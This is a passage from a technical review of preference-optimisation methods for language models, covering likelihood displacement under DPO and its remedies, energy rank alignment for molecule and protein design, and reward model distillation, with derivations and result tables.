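Later papers refine this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already rejects easily, because DPO does not always damp their gradients enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that lowering the probability of rejected responses makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

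### A loss that leaves the level free

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, argue that explanations based on training dynamics leave out a defect in the loss, which they call likelihood underdetermination. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so nothing in it restores the preferred response's probability once that gap is wide enough. After fine-tuning, the labelled responses are far more probable than random text, so any forgetting is likely to lower their probability.

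They trace the defect to a missing part of the objective. If a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses and m is its margin, then, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the average DPO loss can be rewritten as

−(p − ½) m − ½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ].

Only the first term uses the labels. The second is smallest when m is zero, so it keeps the policy near the reference. DPO computes this second term only for labelled pairs, where it constrains the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. If it covered every pair of possible responses, it would fix both.

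Guo and colleagues prove that with the full second term, if an optimum exists, the ratio of trained probability to reference probability is the same there for all unlabelled responses. Responses that win more than half their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that lose more than half have a lower one. If a prompt has one labelled pair, the winner must gain probability, because otherwise every other response would lose probability and the total would be less than one.

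Summing over all pairs of responses is infeasible, so the PRO method treats all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In the version for preference pairs, this amounts to adding imaginary comparisons between each labelled response and everything else, with each side preferred half the time.

PRO raised the probability of preferred responses. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO at β = 0.1 made a Pythia model's answers much longer and lowered its win rate as training went on, while answer length and win rate stayed steady under PRO. With Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, and each method at its best β, PRO scored 29.0 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and DPO scored 19.2 per cent. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, PRO scored 6.06 and DPO 5.52. The two methods differed little on several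 other benchmarks.

### What separates the explanations

The four accounts overlap, but they make different predictions about when preferred responses should fall most and which responses should gain.

| Account | Displacement is worst when | Probability goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hidden states | the model represents the two responses alike | tokens aligned with the difference between them |
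| Unequal gradients | the rejected response is improbable | unseen responses at random |
| Squeezing | the rejected response is improbable and the model confident | the most likely response |
| Undetermined level | the data leave most responses uncompared | no specific prediction |

The one-token experiment supports the explanation based on similarity. The preferred token began with an average probability of 65 to 99 per cent, so it was usually the model's most likely token, and squeezing alone should have raised its probability further. Instead, its probability fell, and the tokens that gained probability were related in meaning to the pair, which would not happen if probability were scattered at random.

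The refusal experiment also suggests that similarity between the preferred and rejected responses matters more than how improbable the rejected response is. The models had generated the harmful pairs themselves, so displacement should have been mild if improbable rejected responses were the main cause. When Razin and colleagues trained instead on responses that other models had written and people had labelled, the preferred responses gained probability. How different the responses were mattered more than which model wrote them. But similarity doesn't obviously explain why fine-tuning on rejected responses helped in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, so the rejected response's starting probability probably matters too.

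The gradient condition allows for both causes, since the preferred response's probability falls only if the rejected response's gradient is large enough and sufficiently aligned with the preferred response's gradient. Guo and colleagues' argument concerns whether the loss permits this fall, whereas the network and the data determine whether it happens. PRO's success therefore shows that changing the loss can prevent displacement, but not which cause was lowering the probabilities.

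*MaPPO* (2025) describes another explanation, which Rafailov and other colleagues proposed in 2024. If responses come from the reference policy, their average log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), equals minus a KL divergence, so it must be negative once the policy has changed. On this view, the fall is inevitable, but the average also includes rejected responses, so preferred responses can still gain probability if rejected ones lose enough. The argument is stronger when the developer has first fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred responses, which makes them typical of its output.

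### Raising the preferred response directly

The simplest remedy is to add a weighted supervised fine-tuning term, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. This term penalises the model for lowering the preferred response's probability along with the rejected one's. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the fall in refusal rates, though filtering the data raised them more. Guo and colleagues object that the term may work against the purpose of preference training, and it does pull the model towards the preferred response even when that response is only the better of two poor answers.

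Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the penalty on the rejected response. Their loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − f β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

where f is slightly below 1. They prove that, compared with one step of DPO, one step on this loss changes the preferred response's log-probability by (1 − f) times a weighted average of g_w · g_l. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback, this inner product was positive for 71 per cent of pairs, so lowering f usually helps the preferred response. The cost is a smaller margin. When Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05, which strengthens the penalty, the model soon produced unreadable text.

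At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred responses it had not trained on was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these responses were much more probable than under DPO. The effect on quality was smaller.

| MT-Bench score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
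| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The setting with the much lower perplexity, f = 0.95, did not beat DPO on either model. DPO clearly improved both models even though the preferred responses became less probable on average. Much of the displacement in ordinary chat training therefore seems harmless, and removing it brings only small gains. Razin and colleagues also suspect that much of it is harmless.

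### The preferred response as a warning sign

When displacement does accompany a collapse, the usual training statistics may not reveal it. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests by calling software tools. Tang compared the agent's own successful and failed attempts at a task, found the turn at which they diverged, and used the two actions at that turn as a preference pair. This produced 161 pairs, on which Tang ran DPO with 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps. Three of them show the pattern:

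| β | Learning rate | Steps | Preferred response's reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | improved |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | collapsed on banking tasks |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | collapsed on airline and retail tasks |

Choosing by margin or ranking accuracy would have meant picking the worst of the three. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that the sign of the preferred response's implicit reward was the most useful guide. The agent improved when this reward stayed positive, but lost the ability to do tasks it had previously managed when the reward turned negative. The best configuration raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355.

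The rule comes from one model on one benchmark, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. The failed runs also trained for longer, and one had a higher learning rate, so the negative reward may be a symptom of overtraining rather than the cause of the collapse. In ordinary chat training, models that have improved often have a negative reward. A negative reward may be a better warning sign in tool use, where often only a few actions are correct and any probability the preferred response loses is likely to go to wrong ones.

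### Whether an explicit reward would prevent displacement

DPO applies the same loss to its implicit rewards as a reward model applies to its scores, so in both cases the gradients with respect to the two values are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues argue that this property lets reward models avoid the problem, but they find a contrast with DPO only because they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to scores and DPO's with respect to probabilities.

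Their experiments are better evidence that an explicit reward model helps. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated less during training than the accuracy of a DPO model trained on the same data, and PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures of poem and slogan writing. But PPO also trains on responses generated during training, so its comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the reward model.

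A reward model's loss also depends only on the gap between two scores, so it does not constrain their overall level. Lowering both scores by the same amount is harmless if the scores of all other responses to the prompt fall equally, since a constant for the prompt does not affect the policy. If the other scores do not change, the reward model now gives those responses higher scores relative to both labelled responses, and reinforcement learning will move probability towards them. Distilling a reward model into a policy by matching score gaps on pairs also leaves the overall level unconstrained.

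Any loss on pairs constrains only the ratios between the responses' probabilities. If the pairs linked every possible response, these ratios would determine the whole policy, because probabilities sum to one. A finite dataset leaves almost all responses unlinked, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises. An explicit reward model helps by scoring responses outside the pairs. Reinforcement learning applies it to whatever the policy generates, which offline DPO does not do. If displacement moves probability towards "Yes", the policy will soon generate "Yes", and an accurate reward model will give it a low score.

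Preferred responses should sometimes lose probability, even when the reward is perfect. At the optimum, a response is less probable than under the reference model whenever its reward is below β log Z(x). In the earlier example with three responses, B is preferred to A, but B's probability falls from 30 per cent to almost nothing at β = 0.01 because C is better than both. The data for a single pair cannot show whether such a fall is desirable or harmful.

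Reinforcement learning can also cause this squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) shows that penalising an improbable response concentrates probability on the most likely one, whatever the source of the penalty. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update. The danger should be smaller than in offline DPO, because a policy seldom generates responses to which it assigns very low probability.

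## Training against a known reward: energy rank alignment

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward of any response. Chemistry software, for example, can score how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. DPO would use such scores only to label which of two responses is better, discarding how much better it is. Chennakesavalu and colleagues published energy rank alignment (ERA) in 2024 and revised it in May 2025. Like DPO, ERA trains on pairs with a simple loss, but it uses the reward to calculate how strongly the policy should favour one response over the other. It also has separate parameters for the temperature and the prior.

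### Energy, temperature and prior

ERA takes its notation from statistical physics. The energy U(x,y) of a response is its negative reward, so good responses have low energy. For each prompt, ERA looks for the policy that minimises

E[ U(x,y) ] + (1/β) E[ (1 + γ) log π(y|x) − γ log π_ref(y|x) ],

where both averages run over the policy's own responses. The β here is an inverse temperature, so a higher value concentrates the output, the opposite of its effect in DPO. The best policy is

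π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(γ/(1+γ)) exp( −β U(x,y)/(1+γ) ).

This is the two-parameter target described earlier, with τ = (1+γ)/β and λ = γ/β. Setting γ to zero removes the prior and leaves a temperature of 1/β. In the earlier three-response example, the row for τ = 0.5 and λ = 0 is the ERA optimum at β = 2 and γ = 0.

Chennakesavalu and colleagues describe β and γ as independent controls of entropy and regularisation, but γ affects both. At β = 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 raises λ from 0 to 0.5 and also doubles τ, from 0.5 to 1. To strengthen the prior at a fixed temperature, a developer has to raise both γ and β.

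The difference τ − λ equals 1/β, so λ is always smaller than τ. ERA can therefore flatten the prior but never sharpen it, and it reaches DPO's target only in the limit of large β and γ. It cannot produce the policies with τ slightly below λ that Omura and colleagues found useful. At γ = 0.1, the highest value in the molecule experiments described below, τ/λ is 11, the top of the range Slocum and colleagues tested in chat.

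### A target preference for each pair

The loss compares two probabilities for each pair of responses, y and y′. The first is the target preference, which says how often the best policy would produce y if it had to produce one of the two:

p_target = σ( [ U(x,y′) − U(x,y) ]/τ + (λ/τ) log( π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ).

The expression inside σ is the best policy's log-odds for y against y′. The unknown sum over all responses cancels, as it does in DPO, so we can compute the target from two energies and two reference probabilities.

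The second is the same preference under the policy in training:

p_policy = π(y|x) / ( π(y|x) + π(y′|x) ).

The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

p_target log( p_target / p_policy ) + (1 − p_target) log( (1 − p_target) / (1 − p_policy) ).

The gradient of this loss simplifies to

( p_policy − p_target ) [ ∇ log π(y|x) − ∇ log π(y′|x) ].

If the policy favours y too weakly, gradient descent raises the probability of y relative to y′. The update vanishes when the policy's preference matches the one set by the energies, which happens at a finite gap in log-probability unless one of the energies is infinite. Beyond that gap, training raises the probability of y′ relative to y. DPO has no such stopping point when a pair has only a single label, the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified.

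One reward in the molecule experiments is the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED), which scores a molecule between 0 and 1. The molecule's energy is −log QED. With γ = 0, the best policy generates each molecule with probability proportional to its QED raised to the power β. At β = 20, a molecule with a QED of 0.90 should be 3.1 times as probable as one with 0.85. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the policy towards the better molecule at different odds. The DPO column assumes β = 0.1, one label, and equal probabilities under the reference policy.

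| Policy's odds for the better molecule | ERA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | +0.26 | +0.050 |
| 3.1 to 1 | 0 | +0.047 |
| 10 to 1 | −0.15 | +0.044 |
| 1,000 to 1 | −0.24 | +0.033 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | −0.24 | +0.020 |

A finite target gives less protection when two rewards are far apart. Chennakesavalu and colleagues assigned an energy of 4.5 to strings that do not describe a possible molecule. At β = 20, the target odds for the 0.90 molecule against such a string are about 10^38 to 1, so the policy will never reach those odds in practice.

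Even then, ERA's push fades much sooner than DPO's. It falls below 0.001 once the odds pass about 1,000 to 1, whereas DPO's push at β = 0.1 falls that low only at about 10^20 to 1. This is because the ERA loss applies σ directly to the policy's log-odds, while DPO first multiplies the change in log-odds by β. For such extreme pairs, DPO's push at β = 1 would fade as quickly as ERA's. A comparison between ERA and DPO at β = 0.1 therefore tests both the graded target and how long updates continue on pairs with a clear winner.

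### What the proof covers

Chennakesavalu and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest ERA loss is the best policy given above. The loss cannot be negative, and the best policy has a loss of zero because it matches every target. Any policy with zero loss must give every pair of responses the same probability ratio as the best policy does. Because probabilities sum to one, the two policies are identical.

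The proof assumes that β is positive, that no response has infinite reward, and that the policy and the reference policy can produce the same responses. It also assumes that the loss is averaged over all pairs the reference policy could generate. With a finite dataset, ERA can shift probability to responses that no pair contains, as DPO can. But ERA's loss stops pushing a pair's probabilities apart once the gap between them reaches its target, so training should disturb other responses less than DPO does.

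The proof also does not show that training finds the minimum. Chennakesavalu and colleagues state that they do not prove gradient descent converges, which would require further assumptions about the network and the shape of the loss. ERA is no worse than DPO or PPO in this respect.

The energy rank alignment experiments all use pairs collected before training. The paper also describes an on-policy version, in which the pairs would come from the current policy. Because training cannot differentiate through the choice of discrete tokens, this version instead samples pairs from the reference policy and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. The paper leaves testing this version to future work.

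### Molecules with the prior removed

The first experiments used a small transformer with two layers and a vocabulary of 324 tokens. It generated molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Chennakesavalu and colleagues trained it on the small molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of about 2.4 million compounds, leaving out the 0.1 per cent whose SMILES strings were longer than 500 tokens. Before preference training, 88 per cent of the model's outputs were chemically valid.

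Further experiments, all with γ = 0, used ERA to steer the model towards chosen values of four properties: QED, the number of rings, molar refractivity (which reflects a molecule's size and how easily its electrons shift) and LogP (which measures how much better a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water). The property distributions moved towards the targets and the generated molecules stayed chemically varied, but fewer of them were valid.

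| Target | ERA's β | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Molar refractivity of 50 | 1 | 82% |
| Molar refractivity of 180 | 1 | 74% |
| 1 ring | 1 | 84% |
| 8 rings | 1 | 59% |
| LogP of 2.5 | 10 | 74% |
| LogP of 7.5 | 10 | 63% |
| High QED | 5 | 54% |
| High QED | 10 | 66% |
| High QED | 20 | 65% |

For each of the first three properties, a smaller share of outputs was valid at the higher target. When the target combined a high QED with a LogP of 7.5, 60 to 68 per cent of outputs were valid, depending on the weights.

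The exact optimum at γ = 0 would probably be far worse than the trained models. For QED at β = 20, an invalid string is at most 10^39 times less probable than a perfect molecule. But there are about 10^125 strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them invalid, so together the invalid strings would have more probability than the valid molecules. Setting γ to zero removes the prior from the target, but the trained models stayed near the prior and far from this optimum because they started from a model that generated mostly valid molecules and trained on similar material.

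This protection failed on a second task, in which the model received a molecule as a prompt and had to produce a similar one with better properties. Chennakesavalu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on pairs made by changing one random token of a ChEMBL molecule. The fine-tuned model too often copied its prompt exactly, so they gave copies a high energy. They sampled four molecules for each prompt and trained on all six possible pairs.

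Without a prior term, fewer than 25 per cent of the outputs were valid. With γ = 0.1, 91 per cent were valid when the goal was a higher LogP and 81 per cent when it was a higher QED, compared with 93 per cent before ERA. The average LogP or QED for a given prompt also rose. At γ = 0.1, the target raises the reference probability only to the power 1/11, so a heavily flattened prior was enough to keep most strings valid. This is good evidence for separate settings, since a developer could greatly weaken the prior without discarding it.

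### Kinases and a first protein test

The 2025 version of the paper adds a search for molecules that bind to two enzymes, the kinases GSK3β and JNK3. The reward came from programs that predict a docking score between 0 and 1. Chennakesavalu and colleagues fine-tuned the molecule generator on ChEMBL compounds with predicted scores above 0.5, which gave 43,381 examples for GSK3β and 7,386 for JNK3. They then scored 40,000 samples from the fine-tuned generator and ran ERA on all pairs, with β = 100 and γ = 0.

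The ERA researchers drew 20,000 molecules from each trained model, removed invalid strings, duplicates and molecules already in ChEMBL, and averaged the scores of the 100 best molecules. The table compares ERA with four earlier generators, whose results they copied from another paper. The ERA paper defines the values in the similarity columns as the average similarity between pairs of those 100 molecules, so lower values should mean more varied molecules.

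| Method | GSK3β score | GSK3β similarity | JNK3 score | JNK3 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 0.996 | 0.219 | 0.987 | 0.264 |
| MolRL-MGPT | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.961 | 0.372 |
| REINVENT | 0.965 | 0.308 | 0.942 | 0.368 |
| GFlowNet | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.437 | 0.716 |
| JT-VAE | 0.235 | 0.770 | 0.159 | 0.781 |

ERA had the best JNK3 score and came within 0.004 of the best on GSK3β. The similarity figures are harder to trust because they imply that GFlowNet, which is designed to produce varied samples, is one of the least varied methods. Researchers more often define internal diversity as one minus the average similarity, and the copied figures may follow that definition. If so, ERA's comparable figures would be 0.78 and 0.74, making it about as varied as GFlowNet and JT-VAE but with far higher scores. ERA would still combine quality with variety, though the margins in the table would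 mean little.

The paper also reports that ERA finds good molecules with few calls to the scoring program. On a 0-to-1 measure of this efficiency, ERA scored 0.989 for JNK3 and REINVENT scored 0.783. The count of calls appears to start only after training, and so to exclude the 40,000 molecules the program had already scored. This hardly matters when scores are easy to compute, but it would if each one required a laboratory experiment.

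A predicted docking score can also be wrong, and a policy that reaches almost 1.0 may be exploiting the predictor's errors. As a check, Chennakesavalu and colleagues ran a separate, physics-based docking program on the best molecules, and it placed them in chemically plausible positions. They did not synthesise any of the molecules, and the reward did not favour ones that chemists could easily make.

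The protein experiment used ESM3, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that generates protein sequences. The task was to choose the amino acids at four positions of an enzyme, tryptophan synthase, to maximise a computed fitness score. ERA trained on all pairs from 512 random variants with γ = 0.001, so the prior had almost no influence. At the higher values of β, the model generated variants with the best possible score after one round of training. Removing the prior carried little risk here because there are only 160,000 combinations of four amino acids and the model produced no invalid ones.

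### DPO on molecules and on Llama 2

The 2025 paper compares DPO (β = 0.1) with ERA (β = 20, γ = 0) on the QED task, using the same dataset and training settings. At the first saved checkpoint, the DPO model's valid molecules had high QED scores, but only about 20 per cent of its outputs were valid. At every later checkpoint, none of its outputs were valid, even though DPO's loss kept falling on both the training and validation data. About 85 per cent of the ERA model's outputs were valid at first, and this share declined slowly.

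This looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Invalid strings had the worst reward, so they were the dispreferred response in any pair with a valid molecule. Yet the policy ended up producing only invalid strings, which suggests that the probability moved to strings outside the dataset. The falling validation loss fits this explanation, since the loss measures only the gap between the two responses in each pair. Good molecules did lose probability, but not because DPO had learned to rank them low.

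The comparison is weaker evidence about DPO as developers normally use it. Chennakesavalu and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 epochs (passes over the data), whereas developers usually train language models with DPO for one to three epochs. The DPO model may have been much better before the first checkpoint. The run also used a setting at which DPO keeps updating on clear pairs far longer than ERA does. Chennakesavalu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune DPO extensively and that other settings might have worked better.

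In the 2024 version of the paper, Chennakesavalu and colleagues also tested ERA on Meta's language model Llama 2, with a weak reward from another AI model. DPO reached a lower energy than ERA, which means a higher reward, but its text was incoherent. Here too, they say they had not tuned DPO well.

The Llama 2 result shows over-optimisation of a weak reward rather than suppression of high-reward responses. DPO's responses scored higher than ERA's on the experiment's reward, but that reward gave high scores to incoherent text, and the DPO policy moved far enough from the reference to produce it. An ERA policy with a low enough temperature and a weak enough prior could fail in the same way. DPO trains only on which response won each pair, so it could not exploit the reward's errors directly. More likely, training pushed the policy into text for which the reward was unreliable.

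A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO and PPO. If DPO's text were still less coherent, its loss would be a more likely cause than the strength of the optimisation.

### Tests with measured protein fitness

A later study by the same group, *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues, 2026), shows suppression more clearly because it uses laboratory measurements as the reward. It simulates directed evolution, in which researchers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best variants. The simulations use five published datasets in which other laboratories had measured nearly every combination of amino acids at three or four positions.

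In each simulated experiment, ESM3 proposed 96 variants, the program looked up their measured fitness, and ERA trained the model on all pairs. The updated model then proposed another 96 and became the new reference policy. After four rounds of training and a final set of proposals, each run had covered 480 variants. The table compares ERA with DPO over ten runs, and with ALDE, which fits a small model to predict fitness and uses it to choose the next variants. Fitness is relative to the best variant in the dataset.

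| Protein | Possible variants | Best fitness found: DPO | Best fitness found: ERA | Runs that found the best variant: DPO | ERA | ALDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| ParD2 | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| ParD3 | 8,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| GB1 | 160,000 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| TrpB4 | 160,000 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0% | 30% | 46% |

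On TrpB4, the enzyme from the earlier protein test, nine of the ten DPO runs ended at the same variant, which was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. DPO proposed the same variants so often that Ibarraran and colleagues had to allow repeats. This is as expected from the argument about single comparisons. A fixed fitness score gives each pair the same winner every time, so the best variant found so far wins all its comparisons and DPO keeps moving probability towards it. ERA's target gives variants with similar fitness similar probabilities, which lets the model keep exploring.

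The effect of this collapse depends on the protein. DPO never found the best ParD3 variant, but the best one it found was on average about 99 per cent as good. On GB1, the difference between finding the best variant in one run and in two could easily be due to chance. On TrpB4, the gap in fitness, 0.91 against 0.81, is large compared with ERA's standard error of 0.02.

ERA did not solve the hardest case, TrpB4, either. ESM3 started with 75 per cent of its probability on five of the 160,000 variants. After four rounds, the correlation between its log-probabilities and measured fitness was 0.33, slightly below the 0.36 before training. On ParD2, one round raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.86. ALDE found the best TrpB4 variant more often than ERA and used much less computation. But ALDE can score every candidate only because few positions are mutated, whereas a generator can also propose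 sequences from spaces too large to list. Ibarraran and colleagues got ERA to find the best variant in six runs out of ten by restricting the model's proposals, for example by fixing amino acids that were clearly beneficial.

### Proteins without a graded target

Other groups have trained protein models successfully with DPO, so the collapse on TrpB4 is not inevitable. In *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO*, Widatalla, Borah and colleagues (2026) trained a model that designs sequences for a given protein structure, using about 660,000 stability measurements on variants of 403 small proteins. On held-out proteins, the average correlation between the model's likelihoods and measured stability rose from 0.55 to between 0.72 and 0.73. Fine-tuning on the stable variants alone raised it to only 0.59.

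They tried three versions of the DPO loss, based on pairs, full rankings and the numerical measurements themselves. The correlations for all three fell within the same narrow range, so for ranking variants by stability, knowing how much two variants differed added almost nothing to knowing which was more stable.

Widatalla and colleagues then used the model to stabilise haemagglutinin, a surface protein of influenza viruses and the main component of flu vaccines. Of the 45 designs they tested in the laboratory, 27 were more stable than the natural protein, with melting temperatures up to 17°C higher. One set of nine mutations, when transferred to two strains from 2024, raised the melting temperature by 13°C in one strain and 32°C in the other.

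In the haemagglutinin work, the model only had to rank candidate mutations, not generate a varied set of them. A policy can give nearly all its probability to one sequence and still rank the rest correctly, so these results do not test for collapse. Widatalla and colleagues also sampled 500 sequences for each of three other proteins. A force field, which estimates energy from physical parameters, predicted that these sequences would be more stable than the natural proteins, and structure predictions suggested that they would fold correctly. DPO had therefore not destroyed the model's ability to generate plausible proteins. The training data may explain the contrast with TrpB4, because a model has to learn general rules to fit hundreds of different proteins but can easily memorise a few hundred variants of one.

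*g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of pairs used in DPO training, which otherwise grows with the square of the number of measurements. ERA has the same problem, as the 40,000 molecules in the kinase experiment make about 800 million pairs. The method groups proteins with mutations at similar positions and compares only members of the same group, on the grounds that comparing distant sequences gives little more than a rough indication of which is better. This made DPO training 1.7 to 5.4 times faster on three proteins. In laboratory tests on two of them, the resulting designs were about as good as those from ordinary DPO. ERA could use the same grouping and might perform almost as well, since its loss also barely distinguishes between large differences in reward.

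The reward can also be a physical energy. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* introduces a related method, energy-based alignment, for models that generate the different shapes a protein can take.

ERA's main limitation is that it needs a numerical reward for every response. Chennakesavalu and colleagues point out that for a task such as making a molecule bind tightly to a protein, an accurate score would be expensive and noisy. No formula exists for scoring open-ended conversation, so a developer using ERA would first have to train a reward model.

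## Training against a learned reward: reward model distillation

When no program can score the responses, a developer can train a reward model on human comparisons and use its scores much as ERA uses a known reward. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. Like standard RLHF, it first fits a reward model to labelled pairs. It then trains the policy to make each pair's implicit margin match the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, without reinforcement learning or sampling from the policy.

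### Matching the reward model's margins

Let Δr be the reward model's score for y₁ minus its score for y₂, and let h be the change in the log-odds of y₁ against y₂ relative to the reference policy. The distillation loss for the pair is

( Δr − βh )².

The loss is zero when h = Δr/β, the change that the RLHF optimum requires for that reward. For the two close answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, Δr is 0.1, so at β = 0.1 training stops once the odds have changed by a factor of e, about 2.7. With a single label, DPO would widen the gap without limit.

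Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss over all possible pairs gives the RLHF optimum for any finite reward, whether or not raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. IPO is the special case in which the reward records only which response won. The loss doesn't depend on which response people preferred, so a developer can add unlabelled pairs by scoring them with the reward model. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, because it scores every response once, before policy training. In these experiments, the reward model trained for 3,000 steps on 16 chips and the policy for 10,000 steps on 32, at about the same speed, so one reward model added about 15 per cent to the compute used to train the policy.

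*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists two other groups that independently used the squared loss, one offline and one with fresh samples. It also describes a soft-label variant, which keeps the DPO loss but replaces each label with the reward model's predicted preference, σ(Δr). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) treats these as a family of methods that differ in how they measure the distance between the implicit and explicit margins.

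The choice of distance doesn't change the target for a pair, but it changes how strongly training pushes towards it. The last three columns of the table give the size of the loss's slope with respect to h at the start of training, with β = 0.1.

| Reward gap Δr | Target change in odds | Squared loss | Soft labels | DPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7-fold | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 22,000-fold | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
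| 3 | 11 trillion-fold | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since a different learning rate would rescale the whole column. At the start of training, DPO pushes equally on close and clear pairs, while both forms of distillation push harder on clear ones. The squared loss pushes in proportion to the reward gap, so a few badly wrong scores could dominate training, whereas soft labels limit the push on any pair to β.

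*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) mixes the soft label with the hard one, which brings back much of the exaggeration for an isolated close pair. If the reward model predicts a preference of 52.5 per cent for the winner, an equal mixture raises the target to 76 per cent. At β = 0.1, the odds then have to change by a factor of about 116,000.

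### Many policies with the lowest DPO loss

Fisch and colleagues also extend the argument about single comparisons to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. A policy then reaches the lowest DPO loss exactly when it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response a nonzero probability. Some of these policies put nearly all their probability on responses outside the dataset.

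Gradient descent would not reach those policies if each response had its own parameter, so Fisch and colleagues also analyse a model in which responses share parameters. In this bag-of-words model, each word has one score, and the probability of a response is the product of its words' probabilities, whatever their order. A DPO update raises the scores of words that appear more often in the winner and lowers those of words that appear more often in the loser.

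Suppose the vocabulary has only five words, all equally likely at first, and "the soup was good" is preferred to "the soup was bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount.

| Change in each score | Odds of winner against loser | "the soup was good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.22% | 0.97% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.20% | 4.0% |
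| 3 | 403 | 0.007% | 57% |

The winner's probability rises slightly, then nearly all of it moves to a string that repeats the winner's distinctive word. At β = 0.1, the last row corresponds to a margin of only 0.6, so DPO would still push strongly to widen it. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, an upper bound on the winner's probability falls throughout training and the repeated string becomes more probable relative to the winner. The winner loses probability sooner when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs leaves less similar pairs undertrained.

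With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, distillation would stop in the second row, where the winner is more probable than it was before training. With a gap of 1, distillation would raise the score of "good" by 5, and the repeated string would have 92 per cent of the probability. So a finite target prevents displacement only when the target is small. The proof that distillation has a finite optimum does not address this problem, because it holds the winner's probability fixed. Adding unlabelled pairs could help, because a sensible reward model would give "good good good good" a low score, but the developer would have to include such strings in the data.

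### Pessimism over a set of reward models

A reward model trained on noisy or unrepresentative labels may itself be a poor target. Fisch and colleagues therefore consider a set of plausible reward models r₁, …, r_k and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. It maximises

min over i of ( E_π[ r_i ] − E_ref[ r_i ] ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting this average removes any constant by which the reward models differ.

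Each reward model r_i has an optimal policy π_i, and r_i equals β log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward that π_i gains over the reference is therefore β KL(π_i ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_i). The KL penalty cancels the first term and leaves β KL(π_ref ‖ π_i). Fisch and colleagues conclude from this that the best pessimistic policy is the π_i with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference, KL(π_ref ‖ π_i).

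The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which in general requires the set to contain every weighted average of its members. Two reward models with exactly opposite scores show why this is needed. Any move away from the reference policy loses reward under one of them, so the pessimistic optimum is the reference policy itself, which is neither π₁ nor π₂. It is therefore safer to treat the result as motivation for the practical loss than as a description of what a finite ensemble does.

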